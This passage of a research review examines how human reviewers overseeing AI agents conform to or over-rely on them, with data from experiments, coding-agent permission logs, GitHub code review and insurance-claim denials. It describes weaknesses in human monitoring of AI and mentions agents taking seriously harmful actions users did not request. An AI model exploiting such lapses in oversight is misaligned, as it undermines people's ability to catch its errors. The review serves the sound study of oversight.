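| Disagreed with the AI | 67–73% | 49–59% |

A human endorsement did not make people more likely to follow the AI. When the AI was wrong, people followed it less often even if the other worker had made the same mistake. They had probably seen the other workers contradict the AI on earlier reviews and begun to trust it less in general.

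Disagreement had a much larger effect. When a worker disagreed with the AI, people were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to follow it if it was wrong. But they were also 14 to 20 points less likely to follow it if it was right, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

The poor quality of the second opinions helps to explain why. Workers who agreed with the AI on 30% of reviews agreed with it on six out of 20. Even if all six of those shared answers were right, and the workers were also right on all five reviews that the AI got wrong, they were right on only 11 of the 20, little better than a coin toss. Their dissent still influenced people. A competent colleague's dissent would probably do more good and less harm.

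The random assignment determined how often the other workers agreed with the AI, but not on which reviews. They may have disagreed mainly on ambiguous reviews, where participants would have doubted the AI anyway. The model allows for some reviews being harder than others, but Lu and colleagues present this part of the analysis as exploratory. The random assignment gives firmer evidence that showing people second opinions made them follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

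Their second experiment tested whether it matters that the second opinion is human. They showed 516 new participants the same workers' opinions, but told some of them, chosen at random, that the opinions came from another AI model. The label had no significant effect on how often people followed the main AI, whether that AI was right or wrong. An ally apparently doesn't have to be human to be useful, although these participants never met the ally.

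In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Those who asked, and whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, followed its wrong answers less often than comparable people who didn't have the option. They did not reject more of its right answers. That would be a better result than from always showing second opinions, but people who chose to ask may have been more careful to begin with.

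Robots can also help people resist a human majority. Zhao and colleagues placed a single robot in a human group doing Asch's line task, where it either sided with the majority or dissented. A robot that gave the correct answer reduced conformity and made people more accurate, almost as much as a human dissenter did, while one that gave a wrong answer different from the majority's reduced conformity but didn't improve accuracy.

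So helping people disagree with a majority does not always help them to be right. If one of the company's agents objects to the retry code because of an imaginary security flaw, the reviewer may feel freer to block the change but learn nothing about the double charge. The faulty change would still be stopped, but whoever repairs it may fix the wrong thing. Tsuchiya and Baba's results also don't settle whether a dissenter on an all-AI panel helps.

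Zhao and colleagues also report that a robot can exert normative influence as a member of a group. The other members were human, so the finding does not show that a panel of machines would exert the same pressure.

A human's endorsement may influence people more in an office than it did in the film-review experiments, where an anonymous worker's label could not exert much social pressure. A reviewer who has to contradict a senior engineer in a meeting may feel some of the pressure that six humans exerted in the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, even if the engineer's approval adds little evidence. The approval may add no evidence if the engineer gave it only after seeing that all five agents had approved.

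### As agents become a larger share of the group

All these experiments used small groups and gave people fixed opinions to react to. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, people and AI agents influenced one another over 40 rounds in groups of 24. In every round, the researchers paired members at random, and each partner wrote one English sentence describing the same abstract figure. Partners then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. Human members earned more money for higher scores, and they knew that some partners might be AI.

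The researchers measured how similar the group's descriptions were at the end, where 1 would mean identical in meaning:

| AI agents in the group | 0 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the group | 24 | 21 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Similarity of final descriptions | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Groups agreed strongly when they had few agents or a large majority of agents, and less strongly in between. With three agents, people mostly described the figure as something familiar, such as a rabbit sitting down, whereas with 18 agents the group settled on lists of triangles and squares. With eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' way of describing the figure than the agents moved towards theirs. People were less happy with the final description with 18 agents than with three.

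After the game, participants looked back at nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been human or AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were about half a point less willing if they thought the partner was an AI. Their willingness rose by about a quarter of a point for each standard deviation closer the description was to the group's average. A description they attributed to an AI therefore had to be about two standard deviations closer to that average for them to be equally willing to adopt it.

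Chen and colleagues interpret this as conformity pressure competing with resistance to AI. In their account, agents start out with similar descriptions and change them little, so a large number of agents shifts the group norm towards those descriptions. People who would resist a single agent's wording then adopt it because it has become the norm. In the group with 18 agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions they took to be AI-made than those they took to be human.

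The account is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody randomly varied what participants believed about their partners, so people may have guessed "AI" because they disliked a description. The reversal in the last group comes from six people. The game also paid people for matching whoever they met next, so even someone who felt no pressure had a financial reason to adopt a common description.

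The pattern across the five groups is also less certain than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions but ran only one group in each, so a few influential members could have changed the result for a whole condition. In another group with eight agents, which ran on a smaller model, the final similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the weaker model, but with one group of each kind, chance could have produced some or all of it. Chance could also have produced some or all of the dip at eight and twelve agents.

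The experiment is still a useful warning about a kind of influence that the other experiments could not detect. Nobody has tested this with code, but if agents write most of a team's review comments, the team may gradually adopt their way of describing faults. A reviewer who thinks in the agents' categories may then find it harder to notice a fault that fits none of them, even if no agent ever disagrees with the reviewer.

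### Group members and overseers

Few of the participants in these experiments had a formal duty to oversee the others. The people in the description game were equal players, and those who faced the mixed groups in the experiments by Hertz and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues were fellow members. The participants who judged film reviews or imagined being physicians made the final decision, but nobody had made them responsible for catching the advisers' mistakes, and a wrong answer cost them a few pence or cents.

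A reviewer whose job is to find faults has a good excuse to disagree, since colleagues expect it. But the reviewer may check a change less carefully after another engineer has approved it, assuming that engineer checked it. Participants in the film-review experiment had no reason to think this way, because the other worker's label did not relieve them of any work or blame.

These experiments also cannot be used to calculate a self-reliance rate for mixed teams. Zhong and colleagues gave participants a symptom instead of asking them to form a judgment. Lu and colleagues could not tell which participants had noticed a mistake and then accepted it, because they showed the AI's answer from the start, as many real labelling tools do. The description game had no correct answer that participants could abandon.

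The direction of these results is therefore a better guide for the payment company than their size. A colleague who independently doubts the retry code will probably make the reviewer more willing to block it, and one who agrees with the agents will probably have less influence than the reviewer's manager might fear. To measure these effects, researchers would have to give professional reviewers real responsibility for faulty changes, show them a unanimous panel of agents, and randomly vary whether a colleague approves, objects or gives no opinion.

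## Automation bias in experiments with a single system

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to approve a faulty change even when there is no group to conform to. Suppose the payment company had only one agent, and it approved the change to the retry code. The reviewer has eleven other changes waiting, so they read the agent's summary instead of the code and approve the change too.

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. An error of omission happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. An error of commission happens when someone follows a wrong output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. If the company's agent only flags suspicious lines and does not flag the retry code, a reviewer who misses the double charge makes an error of omission. If the agent recommends approval, a reviewer who goes along with it makes an error of commission.

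### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer aid to people who did it without one. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The 80 students each used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

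Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

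The aid still improved the students' overall scores. The figures below come from Skitka's averages, with the unaided score on the last six events worked out by subtraction:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
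| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about six fewer on those where it failed. If they kept behaving the same way, the aid would have to fail on about a fifth of all events before they did better without it. But an overseer's job is to catch the system's failures, and the students did much worse at that with the aid.

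The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing 81% or 82% on average when it was right about 94% of the time. So a reviewer who knows that an agent makes mistakes may still fail to check its work. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but this is a correlation, so the attitude may not have caused the errors. In a second experiment with 144 students, people followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions on average, and having a second person at the screen did not help.

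### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain these errors mainly by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks cannot watch everything, and an aid that is usually right makes one task seem to need less watching. The person looks less often at the gauges and more often at the moving target, which obviously needs constant correction. When the aid fails, the person may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked without taking in what it showed. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the person has no reason to go back to checking as often as before.

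This account explains why workload matters. The neglect appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention, and people with nothing else to do monitor automation much better. Reliability also matters, because an aid that performs consistently well gives people fewer reminders to check it. Practice alone does not remove the problem, which Parasuraman and Manzey report in experts as well as beginners.

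The degree of automation may matter too. A presentation for NASA concludes that more automated systems help more when they work and cause greater problems when they fail. At the payment company, a reviewer must still judge the code if an agent only lists lines worth reading, but could skip that step if the agent gives a verdict.

Under the attention account, checking less can be reasonable. Verifying every instruction against the gauges would leave less time for the target, and the aided students scored higher overall. A reviewer whose agent is right about 99 changes in 100 would have to recheck 100 changes to have a chance of catching one error. But a company that relies on the time its reviewers save by not checking cannot also assume that they will catch the agent's mistakes.

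### Wrong AI suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists are trained to notice small abnormalities, so they are a good test of whether professionals also make these errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

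| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group rated only two or three of the 12 images correctly on average, and the most experienced group five or six. However, the radiologists never rated the images without a suggestion, so the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions doesn't measure the harm from wrong ones alone. If the least experienced group would have rated 60% of the images correctly without suggestions, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and correct ones raised it by 20.

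*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions were also simulated. The error rate, 12 in 40, was high enough that it might have put radiologists on guard, so people could be more easily misled by each error from a system that fails less often.

In the more recent *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten mammogram readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports the main results in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers first judged the images without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases.

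On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they identified, fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. They were able to find more of the cancers on their own, so the additional misses look like errors of omission.

False alarms did not have the same effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy breasts that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21%. An experienced reader can look at a marked spot and see that nothing is wrong, but has no such spot to check when the tool fails to mark one.

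A simpler possible explanation, however, is that readers called fewer images suspicious in the second round, for whatever reason, and so found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy breasts. The eye-tracking makes reduced attention more likely, since readers fixed their gaze on the missed cancer cases less often and for less time when the AI was on. But these differences were small, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, so the readers may have looked at many of the tumours and decided they were harmless.

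Changing where people look can also be useful. Jessie Gommers and colleagues in Nijmegen found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Their accuracy improved, though spending less time on unflagged areas is dangerous when the tumour is in one of them.

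### Wrong diagnoses from language models

Wrong advice from language models has misled doctors, even though the models usually provide reasons that a doctor can examine before accepting an answer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases.

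Physicians with error-free advice chose the right main diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained errors in half the cases. The gap was 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other half, the gap on the flawed cases was about 37 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors had no effect on the physicians who did not consult it, the gap on the flawed cases would be more than 50 points for those who did.

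As in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the comparison group received correct advice, so the gap reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of good advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan isolated the harm by comparing accuracy with a baseline. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points.

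Even with a baseline, a doctor can seem to have followed a model when both made the same mistake for the same reason. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them.

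When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. So most of the matching errors would probably have happened without the suggestion, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, which is a reason for caution, although the team published its data and code.

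The overlap was probably unusually large because the cases were difficult by design and the assistant heard only the conversation the doctor led. If the doctor failed to ask an important question, both lacked the answer. Still, the result is a warning for any company that tries to infer overreliance from its records. When a reviewer and an agent approve the same faulty code, a plausible comment in the code may have misled them both, without the reviewer relying on the agent.

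*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each. When GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis, the radiologists gave the same one in 25% to 31% of cases. When it offered a ranked list of five diagnoses with a wrong one at the top, they gave the top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in both formats, so the lists may have been wrong on cases that radiologists would also have got wrong without help.

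The self-reliance rate avoids most of this difficulty, because it counts only people who had the right answer before they saw the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured this rate in 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer and sources it had retrieved, and could change their original answer.

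Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when their initial answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own in only 31 of 48 cases, a self-reliance rate of 64.6%. This is within the 49% to 73% range that Tsuchiya and Baba found for ordinary people with a single AI adviser.

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether each source supported the model's answer. When the physicians thought at least one source supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%). When they thought none did, they kept it in 23 of 25. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because a physician who already found the answer convincing may have been readier to see support in them. But the 35% rate is about as low as the rates Tsuchiya and Baba found when three AI advisers agreed, so a single system with apparently good evidence may be as hard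 to resist as a small panel.

### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject good advice from machines. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, especially when people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake then prefer a less accurate human judgment. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians whose first answer was wrong ignored correct advice in 61 of 171 cases, or 36%. Physicians whose first answer was right accepted wrong advice in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. The two rates were about the same, but ignoring good advice led to more wrong answers because the model was usually right.

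*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early study that attracted wide attention, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

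Later results have been better for physicians working with AI, but have not reversed the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 helped physicians with decisions about patient care, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial, though they would have if they had accepted all its good advice and rejected the bad.

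Evidence from real consultations is also less alarming than the experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors who had PreA's help evidently were not copying its assessments wholesale. But the comparison looked for a general change in the notes, and it would hardly have been affected if doctors had followed a serious mistake a few times.

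Both kinds of mistake can happen because people often cannot tell when a system is wrong. In that case, telling reviewers to trust the agents less would lead them to reject more sound changes as well as more faulty ones. At the payment company, a reviewer might waste an afternoon on a false suspicion and then, short of time, approve the retry code without reading it.

### Whether experience protects

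Experience helped in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. It also describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below baseline.

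But the screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many cancers that they had found without the AI. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone than others to errors of omission. The flawed advice affected the physicians in Pakistan even though they had been trained specifically to evaluate language models.

One possible explanation is that experience protects people mainly against errors of commission. An expert who sees a wrong rating next to an image can recognise the mismatch. To avoid an error of omission, the expert must search a part of the image that the system did not flag, and years of work with a reliable system may make that search seem unnecessary. The studies used different tasks and systems, so this explanation remains a guess.

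*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Finding a misspelt variable takes a glance, but confirming the double charge means simulating a bank confirmation that arrives after the payment has timed out. An experienced engineer would know how to do this but might decide it was not worth the effort after the agent's approval.

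### What a second and third system should change

Automation bias and conformity predict different results when agents that agree are added. If a reviewer stops checking because an agent has already checked, the first agent does most of the damage. If the reviewer still checks but gives in to a majority, the first agent should do little damage and the second and third much more.

Suppose the payment reviewer, working alone, catches 75% of faulty changes. In the table below, the automation bias column assumes that approval by any number of agents lowers that rate by the same proportion as in the mammography experiment, where detection fell from 71% to 39%. The conformity column assumes that the reviewer always checks, then yields as often as Asch's students did.

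| Agents that all approve the faulty change | Catch rate with automation bias | Catch rate with conformity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 41% | 72% |
| 3 | 41% | 51% |
| 5 | 41% | 49% |

With five agents, conformity and automation bias predict fairly similar catch rates, so the company could not easily tell which one applied. Cutting the panel to one agent would raise the catch rate to 72% under conformity. Under automation bias the rate would stay at 41%, because reviewers had already stopped reading the code when the company introduced the first agent.

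Real reviewers would not fit either column exactly. A reviewer may see five agents as more reliable than one, or feel less responsible when five have already checked, and so read even less. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians gave up about a third of their correct answers when one model disagreed, so a single AI adviser seems to have more influence than a single opponent had in Asch's experiment. The conformity column should therefore probably start lower and fall less steeply as agents are added.

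Two other changes would help separate automation bias from conformity. A heavier workload should increase automation bias, because the other tasks take up the reviewer's attention, but it has no obvious effect on a reviewer who has already found the fault and is deciding whether to report it. If the reviewer must record an opinion before seeing the approvals, automation bias should largely disappear, while conformity should weaken but persist, as it did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

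A dissenting agent is less useful for distinguishing the two explanations, because both predict that it will help. Its objection may prompt an inattentive reviewer to open the file, or it may encourage a reviewer who has already seen the double charge to object. Researchers would need to know which reviewers had noticed the error before reading the objection.

No experiment appears to have compared automation bias and conformity directly. Tsuchiya and Baba came closest by varying the number of AI advisers, and the extra switching they found with three unanimous advisers resembles conformity. But participants had to answer before seeing any advice, so they had little opportunity to skip examining the case themselves. The experiments on omission gave people that opportunity but only one system.

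A direct test would combine the two designs. Professional reviewers would examine faulty changes approved by one, three or five agents, and a random half of the reviewers would record their own verdict before seeing the approvals. The researchers would log which files each reviewer opened and for how long. If reviewers who saw the approvals first spent little time on the code and missed as many faults with one agent as with five, automation bias would be the better explanation. If reviewers who had recorded a fault withdrew it more often when more agents had approved the change, they would be conforming.

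## Approval records from systems in use

Companies that use AI agents already keep some of the records such a test would need, including who approved a change and when. In the published records, people approve most of what coding agents ask to do, and they comment on a smaller share of code changes as the volume grows. Very few of these records include whether the AI was right, so they cannot show how much of the approval is conformity.

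### Permission requests from a coding agent

Some of the highest published approval rates come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

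Users were much more critical of the agent's plans and rejected 39% of them, so they do push back in some situations. But plans may need changing more often than single commands do, and users may reject a plan just to ask for a better version.

The 97% also leaves out everything that users have told the agent not to ask about. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used the agent for roughly 750 sessions.

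The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead stepping in when something went wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), describes trust building gradually, but adds that some people may simply have been adjusting the settings to their taste. Neither would be conformity, since these users had no opinion to give up.

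### Why a high approval rate does not show conformity

An approval rate depends on the quality of the proposals as well as on the reviewer. Suppose the payment company's reviewer approves 970 of 1,000 changes. In this invented table, four very different situations produce that result:

| Faulty changes among 1,000 | Faulty changes blocked | Sound changes blocked | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
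| 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 75% |
| 200 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 15% |
| 40 | 6 | 24 | 97% | 15% |

The reviewer in the first row makes no mistakes, the one in the third row approves 170 faulty changes, and the one in the last row blocks mostly sound changes. A company that knows only the approval rate cannot tell which of these reviewers it has.

Anthropic's users may be closest to the last row. In an experiment with planted dangerous commands, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of them. If users stopped dangerous commands at that rate in real work and refused nothing else, 22% of all requests would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% refusal rate. That is hardly plausible, so most refusals are probably of harmless commands that the user didn't want. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than real users.

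A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, because it can rise when the agents improve and the reviewer stays the same. For example, a reviewer who always catches 75% of faulty changes and never blocks a sound one would approve 97% of changes instead of 93% if the share of faulty changes fell from 9.3% to 4%.

Anthropic has also published some evidence about outcomes. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of sessions in which an automated check replaced the user. This suggests that manual approval lets a good deal of harm through. But users chose which mode to work in, the flagged sessions are not typical, and Anthropic was arguing for the automated check. The figures also don't show whether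 users had noticed the danger before they approved.

### Code review as the volume grows

Code review leaves a fuller record, because reviewers can comment as well as approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which others can review before someone merges it into the main version.

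The company reached the goal after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

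People approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Among those a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

This looks more like a shortage of time than deference to AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven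 Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also blamed the volume, which they said led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

Lighter review did not visibly damage the code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss many defects. For example, if a change double-charges one customer in ten thousand, it might be months before anyone undoes it.

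Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether individual reviewers become more lenient with experience. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Between the first tenth of a person's reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Excluding reviews that contained only comments, the approval rate rose from 71% to 88%.

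Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues argue that this fits habituation better than justified trust, since a reviewer who had learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely as before. The argument is weak, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All the agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure code quality.

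Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Either they had begun to check agents' work less strictly or the agents had improved.

Companies also change which code reaches human reviewers. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system that picks out low-risk changes and can approve them without a human reviewer. The system has put more than 331,000 changes into use. These caused far fewer production incidents than other changes did, as expected, since the system chose them for being low-risk.

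If the payment company did the same, its reviewer's approval rate should fall. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the reviewer rejects 30 of them, approving 97% overall. If an automated system took over 500 of the sound changes, the same reviewer would still reject 30 and approve 470 of the remaining 500, or 94%. A rate that stayed at 97% would be a reason to look more closely at the reviews.

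### Insurance claims reviewed in about a second

Review times can sometimes show how carefully people checked a system's decisions, which approval rates cannot show. The best-known case comes from the American health insurer Cigna, where a computer system called PxDx checked whether the tests and procedures on a claim were among those the company accepted for the diagnosis. If they were not, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed off. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

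At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can read a patient's file that quickly, and former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the files. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

This is closer to automation bias than to conformity, though the company's procedure seems to have made it normal to skip the check. The times do not show how many denials were wrong, since a denial that follows a clear rule may be correct even if nobody reads the file.

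A long review time is less informative than a very short one. In the GitHub study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience. The pull requests probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue, since the reviewers were also commenting less.

### When several AI systems have already approved

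No published record of code review appears to show how the rate of human approval varied with the number of AI systems that had already approved a change. The data probably exist. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 84% of pull requests had an AI review by the end and 68% had a human one, so at least 52% had both. The study does not report how often the people and the AI agreed.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found that 61% had no review. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human ones and 31% (4,034 pull requests) had both. The study classified what people wrote, but not whether they agreed with the AI. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test.

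Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review. In 4,773 of them, the product that wrote the code and a different AI product both reviewed it, so these pull requests had at least two AI reviewers. The data do not show whether a person also reviewed them. If someone did, the AI reviews were probably already there, because the first one typically arrived within five minutes.

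The internet company Cloudflare has the system that most resembles the payment company's panel. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven AI reviewers, each looking for a different kind of problem, such as security flaws or slow code. A coordinating agent combines their findings into one comment, then approves or blocks the change. An engineer can type "break glass" to force an approval. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), engineers did this for 0.6% of 48,095 changes in the first 30 days, or about 290.

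The engineers here override a panel that objects, whereas the payment reviewer would have to override one that approves. The 0.6% is a share of all changes, but the useful figure would be the share of blocked changes that engineers overrode. If the system blocked 1% of changes, engineers may have overridden as many as 60% of its blocks; if it blocked 10%, they overrode at most 6%. Engineers also see a single combined comment instead of seven separate votes, and approval from a reviewer that checks only documentation is not evidence about whether a change could cause a double charge.

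### The records that would show it

To find out whether its reviewers conform, the payment company would need to record four things for each change: every agent's verdict, whether the reviewer had seen those verdicts, the reviewer's decision, and whether the change turned out to be faulty. It could then split the reviewer's overrides by whether the agents were right and by how many of them agreed. An invented example:

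| Agents that approved | Faulty changes the reviewer blocked | Sound changes the reviewer blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| 5 of 5 | 24 of 60 (40%) | 6 of 600 (1%) |

The drop from 10% to 1% is useful deference, because the reviewer delays fewer sound changes when all the agents approve. The drop from 75% to 40% is harmful, and could reflect conformity, automation bias, or faults that are hard for both agents and people to catch. Recording the reviewer's verdict before they see the approvals would help distinguish conformity from automation bias. To find out whether the faults were simply hard to catch, the company would need to know how many of them reviewers catch without seeing the approvals.

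The hardest thing to record is whether the change was faulty. Faults in approved changes are discovered when customers complain, but a blocked change never reaches a customer, so nobody learns whether the reviewer was right to block it. The company would have to test a sample of blocked changes, or plant faults itself so that it knows in advance which changes are faulty.

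## Tests of what the reviewer sees and when

If the payment company found that its reviewers block fewer faulty changes when all five agents approve, the cheapest remedy would be to redesign the review screen. It could ask for the reviewer's verdict before showing the agents' verdicts, show an objection next to the approvals, or stop displaying how many agents approved. Researchers have tested the first two options, mostly with one AI system instead of a panel. The third is still largely a proposal.

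### Answering before seeing the AI's verdict

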